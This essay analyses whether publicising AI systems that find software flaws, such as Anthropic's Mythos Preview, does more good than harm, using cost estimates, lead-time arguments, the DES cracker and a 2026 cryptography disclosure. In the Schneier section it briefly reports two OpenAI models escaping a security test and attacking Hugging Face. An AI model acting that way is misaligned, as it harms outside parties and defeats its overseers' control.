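| Share of the harm that the patch prevents | 70% | Assumption, since some users install it late |
| Harm from one such attack without a patch | $10 million | Assumption |

About 321 of the 629 flaws are serious. Other people would have found 48 of these within the year, and attackers would have used about ten. Preventing 70% of the harm saves $67 million.

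The patches also help some attackers. VulnCheck knows of attacks using two of the 442 flaws it attributes to Anthropic. If both attacks followed disclosure, and the same proportion holds for the 629 flaws, disclosure leads to about three attacks. If each attack harms only the 30% of users who updated late, the three together cost $9 million, and the net benefit is about $59 million.

The estimated net benefit depends most on the rediscovery rate. It falls to $17 million at RAND's rate of 5.7% and rises to $216 million if AI has raised the rate to 50%. The net benefit also depends on depletion. If half the attackers would have switched to another flaw, the middle estimate falls to $25 million and the lowest to $4 million. The lowest estimate would turn negative if attackers exploited 1% of the published flaws.

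Under the original assumptions, patching a serious flaw prevents about $210,000 of harm, before subtracting the cost of publication. Glasswing's partners had found 10,000 serious flaws in their own software by May. If they fixed half of them, and those flaws were comparable, the patches would have prevented about $1 billion of harm. Most of Glasswing's defensive benefit may therefore come from these fixes, but Anthropic has not published how many the partners made.

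## When do the fixes outweigh the signal?

The estimates for Glasswing counted attackers who learn of a particular flaw once its patch is public. They left out attackers who learn from the project that AI can find such flaws, and who start searching sooner as a result. They also left out defenders who hear the same news and secure their own systems. With both groups included, the comparison is:

net benefit = *F* + *D* − *T* × *H*

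*F* is the harm that the project's fixes prevent, and *D* is the harm prevented by other defenders who act because of the news. *T* is how many months sooner attackers gain the capability, and *H* is the extra harm they do in each of those months.

In an invented example, the fixes prevent harm worth 40 (*F* = 40), no other defender reacts, and attackers gain three months, doing extra harm worth 10 in each. The net benefit is 40 − 30 = 10. If half the fixes never reach users, *F* falls to 20 and the net benefit is −10, even though the developers wrote the same patches. If the news also persuades other companies to protect themselves, preventing harm worth 15, the net benefit rises to +5.

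A project breaks even when *T* equals its total benefit divided by *H*. In this example, if other defenders don't react, the break-even *T* is four months if every fix reaches users and two months if half do.

### How much sooner?

Estimates of how far Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of its time range from three weeks to more than a year. The low figure is based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed the same simulated network attack as Mythos Preview about three weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Willison (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos Preview, was already generally available.

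The higher figures come from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combines about fifteen security benchmarks, mostly tests of exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead. The two models had looked equal partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both scored near the maximum on older tests.

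With *H* at 10 and benefits of 40, or 20 if half the fixes never reach users, these estimates give very different results.

| Months gained by attackers (*T*) | Every fix reaches users | Half the fixes reach users |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (three weeks) | +33 | +13 |
| 3 | +10 | −10 |
| 7 | −30 | −50 |
| 13 | −90 | −110 |

The larger values of *T* almost certainly overstate what attackers gained. Epoch AI measured how early a capability appeared, but Anthropic gave attackers only the news that it existed. A criminal group that heard the news in April still needed a model that had the capability. It gained time only if the news led it to hire people, prepare tools or start searching with a weaker model sooner.

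General progress in AI also limits *T*. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tracks AI performance on programming tasks, found a doubling time of about 4.2 months for those tasks. Suppose a demonstration reveals a model that can handle tasks twice as long as any known model can. Other models would have shown the same ability eight months later at the slower rate, or 4.7 months later at the faster one. With *H* at 10, the most harm the demonstration could do falls from 80 to 47.

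Security researchers can't lengthen that wait much by keeping quiet. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI, like Anthropic, increasingly sees attack skills as a by-product of general progress, so any company that releases a better programming model may reveal them.

The Cyber Grand Challenge had no such competition in 2016, and may have brought Chinese contests forward by as much as eight years. If *H* were 10 a month, that would be a disaster. But no known attack has used a tool from those contests, so *H* may have been close to zero, and even an eight-year lead would have done little harm if attackers couldn't use it.

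A short lead time also reduces the credit a project deserves for its fixes, if another company would soon have had the same flaws fixed. But the lead time can be longer for the repairs than for the news, because the next good model would have revealed the capability by itself, whereas the repairs needed someone to pay for the searches, check the results and get maintainers to act. This is probably the best reason to think that Glasswing brought repairs forward by more than it did attackers' efforts.

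### Who knows, who can use it, and is there a fix?

The values of *T* and *D* depend on what a project discloses and who can use it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) provides a framework for judging this. It was written after OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, in 2019 because people might use it to mass-produce fake news. Researchers who favoured publication borrowed arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would build their own version anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. The paper examines when those arguments hold.

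How much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from each other, and on whether they can understand and apply it. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone".

*T* × *H* is therefore a sum over groups of attackers. An intelligence agency that already runs such searches gains no time, and neither does a novice who can't use the tools. If skilled criminal groups gain three months and do extra harm worth 8 a month, and a few small states gain six months and do extra harm worth 1 a month, the total is 30, as in the original example.

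For defenders, the framework also covers whether an effective fix exists, how many people will work on one, and how hard the fix is to distribute. These factors usually favor defenders when the flaw is in software. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs update themselves. Attackers may also have found the flaw already, since finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

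In other fields, publishing helps defenders less. In 2003 the cryptographer Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the locks, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Research on enriching uranium is a more extreme case, because the design of a centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against a nuclear weapon.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. AI can exploit social habits, which nobody can patch. People can't easily stop trusting voices they know, for example, and Shevlane and Dafoe cite criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone.

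AI that finds vulnerabilities falls between these cases. Developers can patch each flaw it finds, but models with this capability will still exist. To protect against them, developers have to keep searching their code, and users have to install updates faster. The framework leads to different conclusions for a contest that publishes its code and for a model that only selected organisations can use.

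| | AI Cyber Challenge | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| What attackers would have known anyway | Most of the basic techniques | That models find flaws, but less about how well they write exploits |
| Who can use what the project disclosed | Groups that can adapt code built for large cloud clusters | Mainly companies with a comparable model |
| What defenders received | The same code as attackers | The model, if Anthropic admitted them |
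| Whether fixes reached users | Few fixes to distribute | Quickly for Firefox, slowly for many volunteer projects |

The contest gave attackers more to work with, and its systems wrote only 11 or 12 patches for real flaws during the final, depending on who counted. If it did more good than harm, most of the good must have come through *D*, for example through the system Microsoft built with members of the winning team. Mythos Preview did better in both respects, because outsiders got the news and a very simple method, while selected defenders got a tool they could use immediately.

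Shevlane and Dafoe would object to one step in the lead-time argument: the claim, common among researchers, that publishing does little harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should set this claim aside and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

Suppose each of five laboratories can announce a result with benefits worth 15, and each believes that if it keeps quiet, another will make the news public a month later. With *H* at 10, each expects its own announcement to do more good than harm, so all five announce. But if all five had kept quiet, attackers would have had to wait another year. Together, the announcements bring benefits of 75 and harm of 120.

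The rule makes most sense when all the laboratories in a field can agree to hold back. It isn't meant to measure what a single announcement changed. OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.5 whatever Anthropic did, so Anthropic's announcement alone probably brought the news forward only a little, though the two companies together brought it forward by more.

### Do attackers already know?

If attackers already have a capability, demonstrating it does no harm, and every fix is a gain. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* took this as a sign that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep the capability away from attackers. It agreed with them, and argued that open-weight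 models were already extremely useful for many offensive tasks.

Bruce Schneier came to a similar view over several months. In *April 2026 Archives*, Schneier (2026) called the Mythos announcement a successful public relations play, but thought the people panicking were right about the problem. He saw no reason to believe the model was unique, because the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper, public models. By the summer, Schneier (2026) wrote in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that any American lead was a few months and that all attempts to control the technology were futile.

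He also argued that restrictions hurt defenders. In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face couldn't use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to analyse the attack, because both companies limit what their models will do in cybersecurity. It used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 instead.

There is some evidence that Mythos Preview added little to the search for flaws. When it scanned curl, which other AI tools had already searched, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found issues at a more advanced level than the earlier tools. An attacker with those tools could presumably have found much the same flaws.

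Aisle's result is weaker support than it sounds, because recognising flaws is easier than finding them. Epoch AI describes Aisle as claiming that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic publicized.

The argument is also weaker for exploits, where Epoch AI found the clearest advance. Government tests contradicted Schneier's claim that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 rivalled its American competitors. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model was given 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine to exploit and never managed to run code of its choice. The best models did so for 20 of the 41 on average.

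Kimi K3, an open-weight model, completed AISI's simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, less than four months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it in April. On average, Kimi K3 got through only 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack.

Schneier may be right that the lead is only a few months, but even a lead that short can determine whether a project does more good than harm. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox within weeks. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders with the best closed models can act before others get the same abilities without safeguards.

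Attackers also differ in capability, and Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable ones. A state agency may well have known everything in Anthropic's announcement, but a criminal group with a few good programmers may not have.

### The machine that broke DES

Some people won't pay for better security until somebody proves that they need it. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, built a machine to prove that people needed something better than the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government had adopted in 1977. Officials had claimed that governments could not read messages protected by DES, or that deciphering one would take months on multimillion-dollar networks of computers.

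The EFF built its machine in less than a year for under $250,000, by connecting an ordinary personal computer to a large array of custom chips. In July 1998 it found the key to a message in a public contest in 56 hours. A network of tens of thousands of computers had set the previous record of 39 days.

The machine tried one key after another. A DES key has 56 bits, so there are 2⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 72 million billion. At 88 billion keys a second, trying them all would take nine and a half days, and finding the right one would take just under five days on average. In the contest, the machine happened to find the key after trying only about a quarter of them. Six months later, it and nearly 100,000 personal computers broke another DES message in 22 hours and 15 minutes, which EFF (1999) announced as a record.

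Cryptographers had been expecting such a machine since the 1970s. *The Current State of DES* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1998) explains that their predictions about its falling cost had been accurate, and that the real news was how long the government had denied that anyone could build one. Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, thought the machine did change something, because it was much easier to hide than a project involving thousands of computers across the internet. Nobody could hide a project like that, so nobody could use one to read other people's secret messages.

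The EFF also published a book with the complete chip and software designs. Rich governments could probably have built such a machine already, so *T* was close to zero for them, but a criminal group with $250,000 to spend gained more. The EFF's director, Barry Steinhardt, predicted that a teenager might build one for a science fair within five years.

The possible benefit was large, because between a third and a half of encryption products used DES, and longer keys were a complete remedy. The contest message, once deciphered, read "It's time for those 128-, 192-, and 256-bit keys". A 128-bit key has 2⁷² times as many possible values as a DES key, so the machine that deciphered the message would need about 60 billion billion years to find one.

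The US government began looking for a successor to DES in 1997, before the EFF demonstrated its machine, and adopted the Advanced Encryption Standard in 2001. The demonstration was more useful for persuading people who were still designing and buying products with DES. John Gilmore, who led the project, expected manufacturers to drop DES because customers would no longer buy it. That was only a prediction, but customers who wanted to switch had alternatives.

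Owners of old software often have no cheap fix. DES had one well-understood weakness, which longer keys removed. An old industrial controller may have many different flaws, its maker may have gone out of business, and replacing it might mean stopping a factory. Its owner is in much the same position as the owner of a building with master-keyed locks. Blaze, who later published the flaw in those locks, was among the experts who welcomed the DES machine. Experts could demonstrate the weakness in both DES and the locks, but only DES users had a cheap fix.

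Defenders also don't always need a demonstration before they act. Carlini and colleagues give two examples from cryptography. A competition to design a new hash function, SHA-3, began in 2006 even though its predecessor, SHA-2, was, and still is, unbroken. In 2016 the US standards agency NIST started work on encryption that would resist quantum computers, which were probably more than a decade away. But the people who made those decisions were specialists who could act on a forecast, whereas a company director with a limited budget may need a demonstration.

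It is unclear how many such people Mythos Preview persuaded. Epoch AI looked at 21 notable organisations that had used the model through Glasswing. The number of serious vulnerabilities they recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations had access to the model, and often free credits to run it, so most of the increase belongs under *F*. It is little evidence of how defenders who only heard the news responded.

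Governments responded to the wider trend, most clearly with the Five Eyes warning. But Schneier (2026), in *Essays*, described the warning's advice as pretty much what everyone already recommends, though with new urgency. Defenders who had ignored the same advice for years may have ignored it again.

### Racing while patches are slow

A demonstration might also start a race that defenders lose. Both sides hear about it and start searching for flaws, but defenders have more work to do after they find one.

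On 13 April, Schneier wrote that finding flaws in order to fix them was easier for AI than finding and exploiting them, which gave defenders an advantage for the time being. A month later, in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, he wrote that finding and exploiting seemed easier than finding and fixing. He seems to have changed his mind, but the two statements can both be true if the first is about the model's part of the work and the second is about the whole process. Just before the May statement, he pointed out that many systems can't be patched and that many others never are. A model may write a patch more easily than an exploit, but a company that takes 40 days to install the patch is still vulnerable during that time.

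How the race turns out therefore depends on the system. Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan distinguish several cases:

- Cloud-hosted web applications built on standard software may have flaws that are hard to find, but their owners can check and patch them quickly.
- Household devices and industrial equipment often have flaws that are easy to find and difficult or impossible to patch.
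- Large systems made of thousands of interacting services may have flaws that are easy to spot in the code, but engineers struggle to tell which ones are real.

One recommendation for systems that nobody can patch is to use restrictive, constantly updated firewalls. This gives an owner something to do after a demonstration, though a firewall is not as good as a repair.

A project can do more good than harm overall and still leave some people worse off. Suppose that in the first example, browser users receive 35 of the 40 in benefit and suffer 10 of the 30 in extra harm from attackers, while people who depend on industrial controllers receive 5 and suffer 20. The overall result is still +10, but browser users gain 25 and those who depend on the controllers lose 15.

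Schneier and the computer scientist David Lie raised a similar concern about Glasswing. They thought it sensible to give large software vendors early access, but noted that language models work best on the kinds of code most common in their training data, such as browsers and popular open-source projects, so Mythos Preview was probably worse at finding flaws in medical devices or regional banking software. An attacker who knew one of those fields well could make up for that weakness, but most defenders with the same knowledge did not have access to the model, which was limited to roughly 50 organisations. They also objected to a private company deciding alone which infrastructure to protect first.

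The worry about a race is therefore strongest for old equipment and obscure software, and weakest for products that update themselves. It is also weaker if attackers can't get the model, because defenders then have a head start, but that only helps those who can use it.

### Will defenders win in the long run?

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic accept that the transition will be difficult but expect defenders to benefit more than attackers in the end, as they did with fuzzers. The OSS-Fuzz project now spends heavily on running fuzzers on important open-source software, and the researchers expect developers to use language models to remove flaws before releasing their code.

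Those flaws would then never reach attackers. Schneier also expects defenders to win eventually, because models that are good at analysing software should become better at writing it securely.

Fuzzers didn't help defenders automatically, though, because someone had to pay to run them on software whose maintainers couldn't afford to. Carlini and colleagues themselves say that the advantage will go to whichever side gets the most out of the new tools. Defenders who catch up with one kind of tool may also fall behind again when a better one arrives. Every fuzzer run on FFmpeg had missed the 16-year-old flaw that a language model found.

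If defenders would eventually win anyway, a demonstration helps only by making them win sooner or with smaller losses. To do that, it has to speed up defenders more than it speeds up attackers.

Suppose that without a demonstration, attackers would gain a capability in month 9 and defenders would be ready for it in month 21. If attackers do 10 units of extra harm in each of the 12 months between, the total is 120. A demonstration gives attackers the capability three months sooner, in month 6. If it also makes defenders ready six months sooner, in month 15, the dangerous period shrinks to nine months and the harm falls to 90. If defenders are ready only one month sooner, the period grows to 14 months and the harm rises to 140. Anthropic and Schneier both expect defenders to be ready eventually, but neither has estimated how much sooner Mythos Preview will make them ready.

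## Can a defensive project reveal less and still do its work?

Laboratories and contest organisers can do little about how fast their rivals progress, but they choose what to publish and when. Each way of revealing less reduces a demonstration's effect on investment through at least one of the four channels, but it also leaves defenders worse off in some way.

| Choice | Channel it narrows | Cost to defenders |
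|---|---|---|
| Reward patches instead of exploits | Cost and people, because teams write fewer attacks and gain less practice at it | Weaker tests of whether a patch works |
| Prove a flaw with a crash | Cost, because attackers must still write the exploit | Dangerous flaws may look minor |
| Delay or restrict code | Cost | Fewer people use, test and improve the tools |
| Give defenders access first | Cost, until others get a similar model | Defenders outside the group have to wait |
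| Publish totals without details | Target | Outsiders can't check the claims |
| Fix flaws before announcing | Target, and belief until the announcement | Users don't know to hurry, and nobody else learns of the danger |

Once a project announces a success, none of these choices stops onlookers from believing it or investors from backing the people responsible.

### Leaving out the exploit

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge paid for crashes and patches but not for exploits. But a crash can make a flaw look less dangerous than it is, as Carlini and colleagues found with a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD. Many programs protect themselves against this kind of flaw by placing a secret value next to the memory an attacker might overflow, and stopping if the value changes, before the attacker can take control. FreeBSD used a setting that adds this protection only to functions that store text, and the flawed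 function stored its data as integers. Anyone reading the code might have overlooked this and expected the protection to make the flaw harmless. The researchers noticed the gap only because Mythos Preview tried to build an exploit. If they had stopped at a crash, they might have told FreeBSD's developers that the flaw was minor, even though it could give an attacker control of a server.

A project can also demonstrate exploits on flaws that developers fixed long ago. Carlini and colleagues gave the model a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and exploited more than half. The researchers then described two of the exploits in detail, reasoning that this added no risk because patches had been available for over a year. Attackers can still learn techniques from the descriptions, but they gain few new targets.

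A demonstration that uses old flaws is less convincing, because the model may have read about them during training. In a few cases, Mythos Preview did refer to exploits that other people had published. A zero-day avoids this objection, but researchers can't safely describe one until the software's makers have fixed it.

### Holding back tools and details

Delaying a code release by six months keeps the code from attackers during that time, but also from most defenders. The delay helps only if someone uses the time, for instance by running the tool on important software. DARPA could have given the finalists' code to software maintainers first, but its rules required the teams to publish it.

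In May 2026, Anthropic took a middle course by offering the tools that it and its partners had used alongside Mythos Preview, on request, to the security teams of qualifying customers. The tools included a program that maps a codebase, runs many scans at once and sorts the results. Restricting access limits who can misuse the tools, but also who can find faults in them or adapt them. One company's restrictions also don't bind its partners. Cisco, a member of Glasswing, published a specification to help other defenders build a system like its own.

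Anthropic published totals rather than a full account of its partners' findings because releasing the details before the usual disclosure period ended would have put the partners' users at risk. Totals don't reveal the targets, but a rival would probably find a count of 10,000 serious flaws at least as persuasive as a detailed report on one of them.

Totals are also hard to check. In April, Carlini and colleagues supported their claim of thousands of serious flaws with a sample of 198 reports, in which Anthropic's contractors gave the same severity rating as the model 89% of the time. By September, Garrity's comparison showed that maintainers disagreed with the model much more often. The samples differ, and both the contractors and the maintainers may have judged carefully. But for five months, outsiders could not have known that maintainers would rate the flaws as less severe.

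When Anthropic announced the capability in April, maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws it had found. If it had waited for the fixes before going public, it would still have been waiting in November, when most of the flaws it reported remained unpatched, and GPT-5.5 would have revealed much the same capability in the meantime. Waiting is more practical for a company that repairs its own product.

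Fixing a flaw without announcing it can also leave users exposed. Of the 75 serious open-source flaws that maintainers had patched by 22 May, ten had no public advisory. A company that rushes only updates labelled as security fixes may delay installing these patches, while an attacker can still find the flaws by comparing the old and new code.

A project that stays silent also can't persuade other organisations to check their own code. Anthropic says that Glasswing led many other organisations to search their code with models that were already public. It gave no numbers, but any resulting repairs would be a benefit of the publicity, since these organisations had no access to Mythos Preview.

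### Proving a claim without revealing it

Anthropic wanted to show that it held serious flaws without describing them. It used cryptographic commitments, which work as follows:

1. The researchers write a document, such as a vulnerability report or an exploit.
2. They run it through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string. The version of SHA-3 they used produces 224 bits, written as 56 characters. Changing one letter of the document would produce a completely different string.
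3. They publish the string and keep the document secret.
4. Once the disclosure process is over, they publish the document. Anthropic promised to do this within 135 days of reporting each flaw.
5. Anyone can run the document through the same function. If the result matches the earlier string, the researchers already had that document when they published the string.

Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the document, and the researchers can't feasibly swap in a different document later. To do that, they would have to prepare two documents with the same hash in advance, which would take about 2¹¹² attempts. At 88 billion attempts a second, the speed of the EFF's DES machine, that would take nearly two million billion years. A short or predictable document is less safe, because an attacker could hash every likely version and look for a match. Adding random characters to the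 document before hashing it prevents this.

Carlini and colleagues published hashes of 15 documents covering web browsers, the Linux kernel, a smartphone's lock screen and other targets. They acknowledge that a hash proves nothing about a file's contents, and that the file could even be empty. Until Anthropic publishes the documents, the hashes mainly put its reputation at stake. Even after publication, the hashes can't show that the model worked without help, and 15 documents can't establish a claim about thousands of flaws.

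A zero-knowledge proof provides stronger evidence immediately. It convinces a checker that someone knows an input that makes a program fail, without revealing the input. In *Cheesecloth* (2023), Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues produced such proofs for known flaws in older versions of real software, including the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL. The proof hides the details of the flaw but not which program has it, because the checker needs to know the program. Producing a proof also takes far more computation than running the program.

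Some mathematical claims allow a simpler test. Someone who claims to have a fast way of finding a number's prime factors can publish the factors of a number that nobody else could factor. Anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 without learning how the claimant found 83 and 97. Similarly, the EFF proved that its machine worked by deciphering a contest message. But such a test isn't possible for an attack that still needs more computing power than its discoverers have.

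A project can also let an examiner look at the result in private, as Anthropic did when AISI tested Mythos Preview. This works only if the public trusts the examiner.

With all of these methods, evidence that convinces a sceptical software owner also convinces a rival laboratory. Better proof therefore strengthens the demonstration effect, even when it reveals nothing about how the project got its result.

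### The December 2026 cryptography statement

OpenAI and Anthropic faced a harder case when their models found weaknesses in cryptography that people use every day. Much of this cryptography relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse, such as multiplying two large primes. Mathematicians have known since 1994 that a powerful enough quantum computer could recover the primes from their product, so governments had already adopted "post-quantum" standards that use different mathematics.

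*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had been discussing the problem with the US government since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the most sensitive US networks, that they were progressing faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. The government asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared China might steal it. The secret held for months, which suggests that a few companies can keep a capability secret for a while when they want to.

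The story first reached the public in late November through the rumours that lifted Anthropic's stock price. On 30 November, Anthropic published papers on a separate subject, a theoretical quantum attack on two of the new post-quantum standards.

On 2 December, the NSA told the operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a statement with two other US agencies, the NSA said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but that they posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), responded the same day by urging organisations with valuable data or critical systems to work towards the NCSC's existing deadlines, as Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

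Cryptocurrency investors, whose holdings depend on cryptography, reacted at once. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes several who called for a faster upgrade. One of them, Nic Carter, suggested that a laboratory might have found a faster way for ordinary computers to factor numbers or compute discrete logarithms, a related problem. He suggested that the NSA might instead be worried about Anthropic's papers.

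On 3 December, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid" and had nothing to do with those papers. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, adds that the NCSC learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms. He did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery. He left Britain's deadlines unchanged but stressed that they weren't optional.

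In their joint statement of 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They were also bringing forward the upgrade of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner.

#### What leaked anyway

The companies hid the target for only a few days, if at all. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet security company Cloudflare, said that AI companies had briefed him. When asked what was affected, he replied, "Assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography." Gongora notes in *Digital security* that both systems are widely used. Carter had already guessed the same area, because RSA depends on factoring and elliptic curve cryptography depends on discrete logarithms.

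Officials could hardly have avoided giving this hint, since they had to tell people which cryptography to replace. It probably helped attackers less than the news of the discovery did, because codebreakers have known for decades that RSA would be worth breaking.

VandeHei's article may also have helped rivals estimate *c*. He reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. If that is right, a rival would know that the main thing still missing was computing power, which money can buy.

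Keeping the method secret prevents it from helping attackers only if the companies can protect it. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out that AI companies have recently proved vulnerable to hacking, so spies might steal what the companies withhold. The announcement gave spies more reason to try. OpenAI and Anthropic said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their best models. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone else develop such attacks.

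#### What vagueness cost

The US agencies did not say whether their warning concerned Anthropic's papers, which had come out two days earlier. Geller's (2026) headline, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, described the result. Otto presented the NSA's advice as following the papers. Connecting the two was a dangerous mistake because the papers were about the replacement standards. A company that did so might conclude that those standards were broken and put off installing them, when the NSA wanted them installed.

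Because Anthropic published its method, outside experts could work out how much computing power the attack would need. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM told ITPro, in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would not be nearly enough. Nobody outside a small circle can do the same for the weaknesses in RSA or whatever else the companies found, so the public has to accept official assurances that there is no immediate threat.

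OpenAI and Anthropic defend their research partly by arguing that people come to trust cryptography when it survives repeated attempts to break it. That is true when cryptographers can see the attempts, but a secret attack doesn't help them judge how far they can still trust the older systems.

Publishing a harmless attack while withholding another is sensible, but rivals may infer from the contrast that the withheld work is closer to practical use. Bostrom saw this risk in clumsy suppression.

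The months of silence also carried a risk. Intelligence agencies record encrypted messages that they hope to read later, and no upgrade can protect messages they already have. Between the summer and December, most senders did not yet know they had a new reason to upgrade quickly. Whitehouse said that about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection, so this risk applied mainly to the other 30%.

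#### Could defenders act without the details?

Defenders could act on a vague warning because they didn't need to know how the attack worked. The NSA told organisations to list where they used the older algorithms, replace them, and isolate equipment they couldn't upgrade immediately. A company replacing RSA follows the same steps whatever is wrong with it. Withholding details therefore hinders defenders less in cryptography than in ordinary software, where a maintainer needs to know which line of code is faulty.

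It is too early to say how many organisations the warning persuaded. OpenAI and Anthropic brought their own upgrades forward by years, but they knew the details, so their decisions show how seriously insiders took the findings. Eight large technology companies publicly supported a faster transition, though some already had plans. Google had set itself a deadline of 2029, and an order President Trump signed in June had moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030.

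The effect of an announcement depends on how many organisations act on it, as an invented example shows. Suppose that without an announcement, attackers would have a practical attack in four years and every organisation would finish upgrading in five, leaving each exposed for a year. An announcement spurs attackers on, and they have the attack in three years. Organisations that heed the warning finish upgrading in two and a half years and are never exposed, while those that ignore it still take five and are exposed for two. If half heed it, average exposure is still one year. The announcement reduces average exposure only if more than half heed it, and even then the organisations that ignore it are exposed for a year longer than they would have been without it.

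The government could also have stopped the research instead of the announcement. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, but the companies' statement seemed to confirm that they were continuing. A pause would have left less for spies to steal, but defenders would have had less warning if a rival had made the same discovery in the meantime.

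### Who gains from publicity

Publicity brings sponsors and entrants to contests and customers to start-ups. It also brings capital and recruits to AI companies. Carlini and colleagues ended their account of Mythos Preview by advertising jobs, including some for offensive security researchers. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, so news that impresses investors now affects its share price within hours.

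These rewards come from people believing the result, so keeping the method secret doesn't reduce them. Secrecy also protects a laboratory's lead over its competitors. A laboratory that cared only about profit would therefore often announce the result and keep the method secret, just as a cautious one would, and outsiders can't tell the two apart from that choice alone.

Restraint is more convincing when the company gives something up. Anthropic lost sales by keeping Mythos Preview off the market, which is some evidence that it took the danger seriously. In December, the two companies let the government make the first public announcement and didn't name the models involved. They may have had little choice. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A company that publicizes a model's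 dangerous abilities now risks delaying that model's release.

Contest funders have more freedom to change the rewards. They could hold back part of the prize until maintainers ship the fixes, which would give the winners a reason to stay involved after the publicity ends.

### Anthropic's 2023 policy

Anthropic had considered demonstration effects long before Mythos Preview. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company wrote that it generally did not publish research on making AI more capable because it did not want to speed up progress. It also aimed to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities (even without publication)". It gave the example of its first model, Claude, which it trained in the spring of 2022 and used for safety research instead of releasing. It began deploying Claude only when the model was less far ahead of what the public had already seen.

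Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, as it had earlier held back Claude, but this time it publicly described what the model could do. It also believed it was at least six months ahead, and its earlier reasoning about Claude implied that a lead of that size was a reason to keep quiet.

Anthropic said it spoke up to give defenders time to prepare. In May, it added that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model safely. These are good reasons to restrict the model and warn software owners, but weaker reasons to publish the prompt and the cost of each search. Publishing those details helped rivals at least as much as it helped people without a comparable model.

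In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to think before demonstrating its work, not to stay silent, so it did not break the policy in April. It could reasonably argue that a security warning serves the public in a way that showing off a chatbot in 2022 would not have. But the policy is worded so loosely that almost any announcement could satisfy it. A stricter version would require the company to estimate, before each demonstration, how much sooner rivals and attackers might act because of it, and to publish that estimate afterwards.
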